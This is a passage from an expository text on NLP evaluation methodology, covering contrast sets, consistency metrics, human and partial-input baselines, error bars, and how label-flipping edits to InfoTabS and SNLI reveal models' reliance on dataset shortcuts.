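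Dependency parsing shows how much of a drop in score can come from the choice of examples rather than the edits. The editors looked for sentences in which a prepositional phrase could modify either of two words. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words modify "talks". Changing them to "with great urgency" makes them modify "demanded". The parser scored 78.95% on all prepositions in the original data, 64.7% on the chosen prepositions before editing, and 46.0% after editing. The right comparison is between the last two scores, which gives a drop of 18.7 points. Using the score for all prepositions would have given a drop of about 33 points.

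### Are the edited examples harder for people?

A drop in accuracy from the held-out set to one of these sets suggests that a model relies on shortcuts only if someone who can do the task would do about equally well on both. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four datasets. For each dataset, members of the team who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original examples and one edited version of each.

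| | People, original | People, edited | People's drop | Model's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

In ROPES, readers apply a passage about causes and effects to a new situation. People's scores fell much less than the models' did, though on Quoref they fell nearly half as much. This comparison leaves out the three datasets with the largest drops, including DROP and dependency parsing.

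Some of the edits in DROP's contrast set added a step of reasoning, which would make a question harder for anyone. When Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 edits by type, the model scored 67.5 on those that added a step, 53.2 on those that inverted part of a question's meaning ("shortest" to "longest"), and 47.3 on those that changed the order of events. The model did best on the edits that most obviously added difficulty, which is some indirect evidence that the added steps do not explain its lower score on the contrast set.

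### Contrast consistency

Accuracy on the edited examples says nothing about whether a model that got an edit right had also got the original right. Contrast consistency does:

consistency = (contrast sets in which the model gets every example right) / (all contrast sets)

Gardner and colleagues count the original example as part of its contrast set when calculating their figures. *Break, Perturb, Build* (2021), which generates contrast sets by program, does the same in its formula. Some researchers use "contrast set" for the edits alone. Excluding the original can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, so readers need to know which definition a paper uses.

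In dependency parsing, each of the 150 contrast sets is a pair, so the three published percentages are enough to work out how the parser did on all of them:

| | Edit right | Edit wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 26 | 71 | 97 |
| Original wrong | 43 | 10 | 53 |
| Total | 69 | 81 | 150 |

If the parser's success on the original were independent of its success on the edit, it would get both right in 0.647 × 0.460 = 29.8% of pairs, or about 45. It got both right in only 26 (17.3%), and exactly one right in 114, about three quarters. A parser that ignored the words after "with" would produce this pattern, because it would attach the phrase to the same word both times and be right once. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser has a fixed bias towards one of the two words, such as "demanded" over "talks", and seldom switches to the other. The separate accuracies, 64.7%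 on the originals and 46.0% on the edits, are not enough to show this bias.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, turn this comparison into a general measure. Suppose a model gets *a* examples right out of the 2*n* examples in *n* pairs. The number of fully correct pairs, *c*, can't be higher than *a*/2, and if *a* is more than *n* it can't be lower than *a* − *n*. Between these limits, if the correct answers fell at random, the probability of each value would be

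P(*c* | *a*) = C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) × 2^(*a* − 2*c*) / C(2*n*, *a*)

where C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* things from *n*. The first factor chooses the fully correct pairs, the second chooses the pairs with one correct answer, and the power of two settles which answer that is. The denominator counts every way of placing *a* correct answers among 2*n* examples. Relative consistency is the probability of a result no higher than the one observed.

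For the parser, relative consistency is close to zero. The model tested on ROPES had almost the same contrast consistency, 17.6%, but a relative consistency of 97.8%, since it was right less often overall. I would not rely on the 97.8% figure, because the accuracies for ROPES require an exact match while its consistency accepts any answer with an F1 above 0.8, which makes the model look more consistent than it was. The formula also treats all examples as equally hard. If some passages are easier than others, correct answers will cluster in the easier pairs whether or not the model responds well to edits.

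Relative consistency is meant to supplement ordinary consistency. In a simulated example with 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93.0%, while one with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency has a relative consistency of only 37.1%. Johnson and Marasović would still choose the second model for practical use. Relative consistency is useful for comparing which training methods make a model respond coherently to edits.

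Scores also depend on the size of the sets, because larger sets are harder to get entirely right by guessing. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied the same all-or-nothing scoring to the Winograd schema, a test made of twin sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Scoring the twins together lowers the chance level from 50% to 25%. Under this scoring, RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. With three examples in a set, the average in NLVR2, guessing would succeed on one set in eight. The NLVR2 model's 30.1% is therefore poor, but not quite as poor as it looks beside the 77.8% for IMDb's pairs.

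Larger sets do not always have low consistency. BoolQ's sets average nearly six examples. A model that scored 86.1% on the originals and 71.1% on the edits would get roughly 17% of such sets fully right if its errors were independent, but it got 59.0% fully right. Its errors must have been concentrated in a minority of the sets, whereas the parser's errors were spread over nearly all of its own sets.

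All-or-nothing scoring can also be relaxed by counting an example as solved if a model gets a chosen share of its variants right. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) does this with variants of SNLI and MultiNLI examples, made by replacing words that the premise and hypothesis share, such as "girl", without changing the label. The fine-tuned models and the two language models tested did about as well on single variants as on the originals, but their scores fell considerably as the required share rose. Some of that fall comes from the scoring itself, since with 20 variants for each kind of word replaced, a few scattered errors are enough to fail a strict threshold. Unlike a contrast set, this test also rewards a model for keeping the same answer, so a model that never changes its answer is perfectly stable on it.

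### A floor and a ceiling for InfoTabS

InfoTabS does not allow a consistency score, but it does have two other reference points: models that never see the right table, and people.

Gupta and colleagues turned each table into a paragraph with one sentence per row, in the form "The *key* of *title* are *value*", and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the result. They also trained it on the hypotheses alone, and on hypotheses that each came with a randomly chosen wrong table. The model scores are averages over three training runs, in per cent:

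| | α1 (held-out) | α2 (edited) | α3 (unseen domains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large with the table | 74.88 | 65.55 | 64.94 |
| Hypothesis only | 60.48 | 48.26 | 48.89 |
| Swapped table | 65.11 | 52.55 | 50.21 |
| People | 84.04 | 83.88 | 79.33 |

Subtracting one row from another gives quite different impressions of the same model:

| Points | α1 | α2 | α3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop from α1 | – | 9.3 | 9.9 |
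| Lead over chance (33.3%) | 41.5 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Lead over hypothesis only | 14.4 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| Lead over swapped table | 9.8 | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| Gap to people | 9.2 | 18.3 | 14.4 |

The model loses nearly 10 points on each of the harder sets, α2 and α3. But its lead over a model that isn't shown the table does not shrink and, if anything, grows. The gap between its accuracy and human accuracy doubles on α2 and grows by about half on α3.

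The drop in accuracy measures reliance on shortcuts only if the sets are otherwise equally difficult. That assumption is reasonable for α2, where people did as well as on α1, but not for α3, where they did 4.7 points worse. Nearly half of the model's 9.9-point drop on α3 may therefore come from harder or more ambiguous examples.

Subtracting the hypothesis-only score is meant to remove what a model could have gained from cues in the wording. The drop and the steady lead are then compatible: the cues are worth about 12 points less on α2 and α3, and the full model loses slightly less than that. A rough calculation makes the same point. Suppose that a model works out a share *r* of the labels from the table and guesses the rest from cues, and that these guesses are as accurate as the premise-free model, *f*. Its accuracy *A* is then

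*A* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*f*, so that *r* = (*A* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

When *f* is the hypothesis-only score, *r* is 36% on α1, 33% on α2 and 31% on α3. When *f* is the swapped-table score, *r* is 28%, 27% and 30%. On this reading, RoBERTa-large could work out roughly three in ten labels on every set, and it scored higher on α1 mainly because a larger share of its guesses were right there.

That reading relies on the untested assumptions that the cues work as well on examples the model can't solve as on those it can, and that the model uses the cues whenever it can't solve an example. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, rewrote the premises of examples whose labels could be guessed without them, and a model trained on the full pairs still labelled most of the new versions correctly. A model may solve by inference many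 examples that it could also have guessed, and simple subtraction would then underestimate how many it solves by inference.

A hypothesis-only score can also be too low a floor. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together gave away the label. Neither word did so alone, so a hypothesis-only classifier could learn nothing from them, but a model that saw both sentences could get everything right without any inference. The researchers then looked for similar patterns in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the premise noun "camera", the model correctly chose contradiction, apparently because children in front of cameras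 are usually smiling in the training captions. A full model can use such patterns too, and subtracting a hypothesis-only score does not remove their contribution to its accuracy.

The choice of baseline matters even among models that don't see the right table. On α1, RoBERTa-large scored 59.8% when every hypothesis came with the same meaningless sentence, 60.5% with the hypothesis alone and 65.1% with a swapped table. Gupta and colleagues recommend using the best score achieved without the right table as the baseline, which here is 65.1%. This reduces the model's lead over the baseline on α1 to under 10 points, but the pattern across the three sets stays the same.

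The drop also depends on how the table is formatted for the model. RoBERTa-large scored 75.1% on α1, 69.0% on α2 and 64.6% on α3 when the same tables were written as plain lists of keys and values instead of sentences. This change reduced the drop on α2 from 9.3 points to 6.0 but made almost no difference to held-out accuracy.

### What the human score measures

The human figures give the share of pairs on which at least three of five workers chose the label that the hypothesis's writer had intended. Pairs without a majority (45 in α1, 58 in α2 and 79 in α3) counted as errors. Single workers chose the intended label less often than the panel, 78.5% of the time on α1, 77.7% on α2 and 73.2% on α3. RoBERTa-large scored 3.6 points below single workers on α1, 12.2 below on α2 and 8.3 below on α3.

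The gap between model and human accuracy is smallest on α1 in either comparison, probably in part because the model had trained on sentences by the same writers. The human score is not a strict ceiling, because a model that had learned how these writers use "neutral" could in principle score higher than the panel on the disputed pairs without understanding the tables any better.

Human baselines often come with too little detail for a reader to make such checks. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants. InfoTabS is unusually good because it gives the votes behind each figure.

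### How large a difference could be chance

Test examples are a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent examples right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error of RoBERTa-large's accuracy is 1.0 point on α1 and 1.1 points on α2, with 1,800 examples in each. The standard error of the difference between two separate sets is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is about 1.5 points here. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. The drops of 9.3 and 9.9 points are much larger than this margin.

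The examples aren't independent, however. Each InfoTabS table comes with nine hypotheses, and a table that confuses a model may cost it several answers at once. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how far scores within a group rise and fall together:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score on example *i*, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different examples that share a group. In Miller's tests, clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a set of reading questions from school exams.

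Nobody has published this correction for clustering in InfoTabS, but it could at most triple the margin, to about 8.9 points. That would happen if all nine answers about a table were always right or wrong together, so that each set amounted to 200 independent observations. Both drops would still exceed this margin, though only just on α2. The lead over the hypothesis-only model grows by 2.9 points from α1 to α2, but the margin on that comparison could be as large as 4.4 points even before correcting for clustering, so the data are consistent with a lead that stays the same.

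Chance affects scores on small contrast sets much more. For two scores on the same or matched examples, Miller recommends analysing the difference on each example. This pairing usually narrows the margin of error, because models tend to find the same questions hard. For the parser, it widens the margin, because getting one version right usually meant getting the other wrong. The margin on the parser's 18.7-point drop is about 11 points if the two sets of scores are treated as unrelated and nearly 14 if they are paired. The human checks, with about 100 examples per dataset, could not reliably detect a drop of 5 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using these textbook margins for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples, so the figures for the parser and the human checks are only a rough guide.

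A margin of this kind accounts for the choice of examples but not for random variation between training runs, which caused the wide spread of HANS scores in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Averaging three runs, as Gupta and colleagues did, helps a little. A contrast-set score from a single run may reflect that run more than the model, however many examples the set has.

Many published scores still come without any margin, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating them.

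### Why failure says more than success

If a contrast set's labels are right, a model's failure on it remains a failure, whatever its results on other tests. For example, the parser scores 95.7% on a standard English parsing test, but the 150 pairs still exposed a weakness. An ordinary test would probably have missed it, because any particular combination such as "demanded talks with" is rare.

A good score on a contrast set is much weaker evidence than a bad one, because every contrast set leaves out some possible edits. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a good score gives at best an upper limit on how well the model handles all the possible edits.

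The edits may also contain cues of their own. Gardner and colleagues suggested that the IMDb model already handled the tested phenomena fairly well, because its consistency was 77.8%. But their editors turned bad reviews into good ones with words such as "perfect" and "hilarious", so a model could label many of the edited reviews correctly just by weighing positive words against negative ones. Scoring examples in groups doesn't rule out such shortcuts. When Elazar and colleagues deleted both nouns that the pronoun could refer to from the Winograd sentences, RoBERTa-large still got both sentences in a pair right 40.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

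Wrong labels also make low scores harder to interpret. If one label in six is open to dispute, as in α2, a single failure is weak evidence against a model, and disputed labels lower consistency more than accuracy. Someone who agreed with 84% of the labels, with disagreements scattered at random, would agree with both labels in only about 71% of pairs. A low score therefore counts against a model only to the extent that people do better on the same examples. People scored 18 points higher than RoBERTa-large on α2, which is a stronger reason to doubt the model than its drop from α1.

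## What do label flips reveal about shortcuts?

Accuracy can drop for many reasons. But when every edit in a test set flips the label, a shortcut lowers accuracy because its cue now points to the wrong answer, and we can calculate the size of that drop with simple arithmetic.

### How a flip turns a cue against the model

Suppose a model chooses between entailment and contradiction by relying on a cue, and an edit flips the correct label but leaves the cue in place. The model gives the same answer for both versions, so it gets exactly one of them right. The cue can be a word in the hypothesis, something in the premise, or the number of words they share, so a flip can expose shortcuts that a hypothesis-only classifier misses.

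Now suppose that the model follows such a cue in a share *s* of its decisions, and that the cue is right with probability *a* on the original examples. The model makes its other decisions in some other way, with accuracy *c* on both versions. Then

accuracy on originals = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*c*

accuracy on edits = *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*c*

and subtracting one from the other gives

drop = *s*(2*a* − 1)

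Suppose a model judges 100 sentences. It follows a cue on 40 of them, and the cue is right 80% of the time, which gives 32 correct answers. It works out the other 60 from the premise and gets 54 right, for a total of 86. After the edits flip the labels, the cue is right on only 8 of the 40. The model still gets 54 of the others right, so its total falls to 62. The drop is 24 points, or 0.4 × (2 × 0.8 − 1).

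Since 2*a* − 1 can't exceed 1, a drop of 24 points means the model followed cues in at least 24% of its decisions. But a cue that is right only half the time produces no drop, even if the model never uses the premise. Contrast consistency would still detect this, because the model gets one answer wrong in every pair.

The formula assumes that the labels are correct, that the edits neither remove the old cue nor add a new one, that the model relies on the cue equally often in both versions, and that the edits don't make the other decisions harder. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice.

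The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the term "sensitivity tests" for tests in which the correct label changes, and "invariance tests" for those in which it stays the same.

### Which correlations count as artefacts

A flip causes a drop only if the data contain cues that are right more than half the time. The assumption behind *Competency Problems*, that no single word should predict the label, sets a strict standard for what counts as such a cue. Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets it a competency problem. With two labels, this means

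*p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5

for every feature *x*ᵢ of the input, such as the presence of one word. In a dataset for such a task, any correlation between a single word and a label is an artefact, including correlations that seem sensible. A film review that contains "amazing" is more likely to be positive than negative, but a competent reader wouldn't decide from that word alone, since it can also occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to sort reviews should use the correlation. Their standard is for tests of whether a machine understands how words combine.

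They model the origin of artefacts as a process of rejection. A writer draws an example from an unbiased pool. If it contains a certain word and has a label that seems not to suit the word, the writer discards it with probability *r* and draws again. The share of examples containing the word that have the favoured label is then

*p* = 1 / (2 − *r*)

With no bias this share is 0.5, and with *r* = 0.75 it is 0.8. Collecting more examples in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't bring the share closer to 0.5.

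The model leads to a statistical test. If a word occurs *n* times and a share *p̂* of those occurrences has a given label, the test computes

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

where *p*₀ is the share expected without bias, which is one third for SNLI's three labels. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI and set a threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely, which works out at a *z* of about 5. The word "sleeping", with 88% of 108 occurrences labelled contradiction, has a *z* of about 12. A word that occurs 10,000 times would pass the threshold with a share of only 36%. The test therefore picks up very common words that lean slightly towards one label. The strongest evidence for neutral came from "for" and "to", and for entailment from "there". Rankings based on the share alone miss such words.

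Gardner and colleagues tested whether models learn these slight leanings by giving a small model trained on SNLI just one word at a time as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The high-scoring words raised the model's probability for their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

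A model may not use every correlation in the data. *UNMASK* examined ten features that correlate with MultiNLI's labels and found that BERT and RoBERTa both relied on six, while only BERT relied on another three. Three measures of word overlap had the largest effects, changing the predicted probability by 11 to 15 points.

The same test may explain why the parser kept attaching phrases to the same word. Gardner and colleagues applied it to verb-preposition combinations in the type of data the parser was trained on. Many of the combinations that appear in the contrast set had a statistically significant or nearly significant association with one attachment. A parser that had learned these associations would keep choosing the same attachment after the edits.

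Edits that flip the label half the time remove such cues, but edits that always flip it reverse them. The reversal is weaker if the editors add the word themselves. Let *e* be the share of edited sentences containing a word in which the editor inserted it, and suppose that editors insert it equally often for both labels. When every edit flips the label, the share *p* becomes

*p*′ = (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*) + *e*/2

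If a word has *p* = 0.8, that value falls to 0.2 if editors never insert the word, and to 0.35 if they inserted half of its occurrences. In both cases, the word then favours the opposite label.

### Objections to the single-word standard

Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a word can correlate with the label without affecting it, and can affect the label without correlating with it. If restaurant reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" leaves the sentence positive. "Delicious" also predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "disappointing" changes the label. Under the competency standard, both words are artefacts. Yet a model that relies on "pizza" will fail on reviews by people with other tastes, whereas "delicious" means the same to all reviewers.

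For the opposite case, suppose reviewers negate exactly half of their positive sentences and half of their negative ones. "Delicious" then occurs equally often in praise ("was delicious") and in complaints ("wasn't delicious"), and so does "wasn't". Neither word predicts the label, yet changing either one flips it. In Eisenstein's example, only this exact balance removes every single-word correlation, and ordinary text will almost never achieve it. He concludes that a correlation is necessary for a harmful shortcut but not sufficient. People must use their knowledge of the task to decide which words should not affect the label.

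*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) refines this with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a feature would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" in a contradiction often has high necessity and low sufficiency, so a model must consider it but shouldn't predict contradiction from it alone. Word overlap is similar, because changing a shared word in an entailed hypothesis usually means the premise no longer entails it.

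This complicates the use of flips. To check whether a model relies on "not" alone, an editor has to keep "not" and change the label by altering something else, and the model then needs to understand the new material as well. Joshi and colleagues show how much this can matter for word overlap. They fine-tuned two models on MultiNLI and tested them on non-entailed examples from two sources: HANS, and the MultiNLI development examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

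| | HANS | MultiNLI, high overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2 | 93.6 |

HANS requires models to handle passives and adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI's examples of this kind. RoBERTa-large evidently doesn't predict entailment whenever the words match, and part of its low score on HANS may come from these unfamiliar constructions. That explanation fits BERT's 12.9% less well, since failing to understand the sentences wouldn't by itself make a model wrong so consistently.

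Another objection is that balancing single words leaves other shortcuts in place. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give a four-phrase training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and it will then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would leave the same problem with longer combinations, and balancing every combination would leave the model nothing to learn.

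Combinations of features matter in real data too. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) criticises the test in *Competency Problems* for considering features one at a time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) ranks pairs of adjacent words in SNLI by a measure that combines how reliably a pair predicts a label and how often it occurs. Each of the top 15 pairs for contradiction predicts that label with a probability above 0.85.

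Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that some correlations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and readers need such defaults when a text leaves something unsaid. Researchers don't agree on what makes a correlation spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a literature review, found several uses of the word, which depend on what developers want from their systems.

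A test based on flips avoids much of this dispute. If an edit changes the correct label and the model's answer stays the same, at least one of the two answers is wrong, whether the model relied on a crowd worker's habit or on a sensible default. The test therefore can't show which one it relied on.

### Scores on α2, label by label

If the flips cause the drop on α2, it should appear in the entailments and contradictions but not in the neutral hypotheses, which the experts left alone. Gupta and colleagues report an F1 score for each label, which here combines the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct with the share of the label's examples that it finds. For RoBERTa-large, with the tables written as paragraphs, the scores are:

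| | α1 | α2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 74.69 | 57.06 | −17.6 |
| Contradiction | 69.85 | 62.14 | −7.7 |
| Neutral (not edited) | 77.85 | 80.36 | +2.5 |

The pattern is the same when the tables are lists of keys and values. Entailment falls by 21.1 points and contradiction by 8.6, while neutral rises by 0.5.

The overall drop of 9.3 points understates the effect of the edits, because a third of α2 consists of neutral hypotheses, which nobody edited. If accuracy on those stayed the same, accuracy on the edited hypotheses fell by about 14 points. The neutral and edited hypotheses concern the same 200 tables, so if α2 had happened to get harder tables, accuracy on the neutral hypotheses should have fallen too.

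The F1 score for entailment may have fallen further than the score for contradiction because of how people write false sentences. An expert who makes a true sentence false can add a familiar cue such as "never", which helps the model. When an expert makes a false sentence true, the new version may keep some of the phrasing that the original writer used to signal a contradiction, which misleads the model. The F1 scores fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because each error affects the scores of both the correct label and the label the model predicted.

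### Entailment against contradiction

A cleaner test removes the neutral label. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Data Augmentation Framework for Enhancing Tabular Reasoning*, trained two classifiers based on RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa-large. One decides whether a hypothesis is neutral, and the other decides between entailment and contradiction. They used this design so they could add automatically generated training data with no neutral examples, but the results without the added data are the useful ones here.

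The classifier for neutral hypotheses did slightly better on α2 than on α1, with 85.33% against 82.94%. The classifier for entailment and contradiction, for which guessing gives 50%, did much worse. Kumar and colleagues also trained it on smaller portions of InfoTabS, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Share of training data | α1 | α2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.92 | 50.17 | −0.3 |
| 5% | 65.75 | 43.81 | 21.9 |
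| 15% | 69.14 | 47.31 | 21.8 |
| 25% | 69.75 | 49.79 | 20.0 |
| All | 73.58 | 56.92 | 16.7 |

With all the training data, the model's lead over guessing shrank from 23.6 points to 6.9. The same model scored 70.58% on α3, which has new tables but no flipped labels.

The row for 5% is the most informative. Before any training on InfoTabS, the classifier scored around chance on both sets. A little training raised its accuracy by almost 16 points on α1 but lowered it by more than 6 on α2. The classifier had learned something about the labels that helped on ordinary examples but hurt on flipped ones.

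A score below chance is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop that stays above chance. If the sentences in α2 were too difficult, the classifier would guess, and its accuracy would fall towards 50%. To score clearly below 50%, it has to use information about the label in the wrong direction. Reversing all its answers on α2 would have raised its score from 43.81% to 56.19%.

The shortfall of 6.2 points is also larger than chance would normally produce. The two labels account for 1,200 examples in α2, so the standard error for a guessing model is 1.4 points, less than a quarter of the shortfall. Each table has about six of these examples. If the answers about a table were always right or wrong together, the 95% margin would be 6.9 points, which exceeds the shortfall, but that much clustering is very unlikely. The scores of 47.31% and 49.79% are too close to 50% to support the same argument,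 as is the 47.58% that another small model, ALBERT-base, scored on α2 after training on all the data.

McCoy and colleagues found a more extreme version of this result on HANS, where accuracies were mostly below 10% even though guessing would give 50%.

For the classifier trained on all of InfoTabS, the formula for the drop gives only a wide range. The drop of 16.7 points means that it followed cues in at least 17% of its decisions. To get an upper limit, suppose that it made every other decision correctly, so that *c* = 1. Adding the two equations for accuracy then gives

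1 − *s* = (accuracy on α1) + (accuracy on α2) − 1

which comes to 30.5%. On this assumption the classifier worked out about 30% of the labels from the table and took the other 70% from cues, counting a pure guess as a cue that is right half the time. The same calculation gives 10% worked out from the table with 5% of the training data, 16% with 15% and 20% with 25%. The implied accuracy of the cues stays at 62–63% throughout. This is a rough estimate, because α1 and α2 contain different sentences and no model makes all its other decisions correctly. But it suggests a reason why the score on α2 passes 50% only with more data: the cues don't become less misleading, and the model needs them less often.

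### BERT on revised SNLI pairs

The SNLI collection of Kaushik and colleagues allows a similar comparison for pairs of sentences. They fine-tuned BERT on original SNLI pairs only and tested it on originals, on pairs with a revised premise and on pairs with a revised hypothesis. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Original pairs used in training | Original | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
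|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Always choosing the most frequent label would score 34.6% on the revised pairs, so the model trained on 1,670 pairs scored only about 5 points higher than that baseline on revised premises. Training on 300 times as many pairs raised every score but did not reduce the drop, which was 32.5 points with the smallest training set and 36.1 with the largest.

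The formula needs a small change for three labels. On revised premises, a cue in the unchanged hypothesis is right with probability (1 − *a*)/2, as it was for the hypothesis-only classifier, so the drop becomes

*s*(3*a* − 1) / 2

If shortcuts explain the whole 36.1-point drop, BERT followed such cues in at least 36% of its decisions, even after training on 500,000 pairs. If it made all its other decisions correctly, it followed cues in about half of its decisions, and the cues were right in 81% of those cases on the original pairs. That is well above the 69.0% that a hypothesis-only classifier scored on SNLI, so BERT would have to follow cues mainly where they are reliable, as with "nobody" and "sleeping". This is plausible, but the revised premises may also have been harder to judge, in which case shortcuts explain only part of the drop.

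When the workers revised hypotheses, they changed some of the cues along with the labels, so BERT's smaller drop on those pairs doesn't show that it understood them better.

### Other explanations for the drop

Wrong labels are the easiest rival explanation to check. Suppose that α1's labels were all correct and that a share *w* of α2's were wrong, regardless of which examples the model found difficult. With two possible labels, accuracy would fall from *A* to *A* − *w*(2*A* − 1). The fully trained classifier's fall from 73.58% to 56.92% would require 35% of α2's labels to be wrong, and the fall for the classifier trained on 5% of the data would require 70%. Workers agreed with the intended labels about equally often on α1 and α2, roughly 84% of the time, which rules out errors on that scale.

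Wrong labels could matter more for the revised SNLI premises. The later panel disputed about one in six of these labels. Even if all the disputed labels were wrong, they would lower a model's score by at most 17 or 18 points, about half of the 36-point drop.

The edited sentences might instead contain wording that is unfamiliar to models. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to tell revised pairs from originals. Two thirds of the pairs were revised, so answering "revised" every time would score 66.7%. BERT scored 64.8% for revised premises and 69.7% for revised hypotheses, which suggests that the wording was not noticeably different. The same method did detect a difference in edited film reviews, where BERT scored 77.3% against a baseline of 50%. Nobody has published this check for α2, but its experts changed only about two words per sentence. In HANS, McCoy and colleagues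 guarded against unfamiliar verbs by using only those that occur at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MultiNLI's training data. The sentence patterns can still be unfamiliar, as the comparison by Joshi and colleagues shows.

The remaining possibility is that the edits require harder inferences, but two results give good reason to doubt this for α2. People did as well on α2 as on α1, and models that had never trained on InfoTabS did no worse on α2 than on α1. Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on other NLI datasets, then tested it on both sets. It scored 53.6% on α1 and 53.7% on α2 after training on SNLI, and 53.8% and 55.3% after training on MultiNLI. These models were weak and had less accuracy to lose, but they should still have done somewhat worse on α2 if it were harder in itself. The drop appeared only in models that had trained on hypotheses by InfoTabS's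 own writers.

The case is less clear for SNLI. Some revised premises require inferences that are unusual in the original data. In one, a woman rides her bicycle "in the competition for people above 7 ft", which is meant to entail that a tall person is on a bike. In another, a man stands on a river bank "with only a camera", which is meant to contradict the hypothesis that he is fishing. A model could get such pairs wrong without relying on any cue in the hypothesis, so the estimate that BERT followed cues in at least 36% of its decisions may be too high.

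## What happens when the premise is edited instead of the hypothesis?

Editors can revise a table and leave the hypothesis and its artefacts unchanged, as Kaushik and colleagues' workers did with SNLI premises. If someone changes the Length row of *Breakfast in America* from 46:06 to 125 minutes, the hypothesis that the album lasts 46 minutes changes from an entailment to a contradiction. A hypothesis-only rule still gives the old label, and so does a model that answers from the real running time it learned in pre-training. The edited hypotheses in α2 can't expose this reliance on memory, because they are paired with real tables, and a model that has memorised much of Wikipedia would score well on those.

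Tables are convenient for such edits because their rows are more or less independent, so an editor can change one without rewriting the rest. Gupta and colleagues used this property in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* to examine the RoBERTa-large model that scores 74.9% on α1. They edited hypotheses, deleted rows and replaced values, and tested the model without training it on any of the edits.

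### Hypothesis edits with a predictable label

The hypothesis edits, which serve as a comparison for the table edits, change names, numbers, dates, quantifiers and negations. A program made many of them. It had to assign the correct label to each new hypothesis without interpreting the table, and words such as "over" and "before" made that possible. The film *Bridesmaids* lasts 125 minutes, so its table contradicts the hypothesis that it runs for over three hours. A film that doesn't run for over three hours doesn't run for over four either, so the program can raise the number and keep the label. With "before", the program can instead make the date later when the hypothesis is true, because an album that came out before 1985 also came out before 1990.

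| Word in the hypothesis | Raising the number keeps the label if it is | Lowering the number keeps the label if it is |
|---|---|---|
| over, more than, after | contradiction | entailment |
| under, less than, before | entailment | contradiction |

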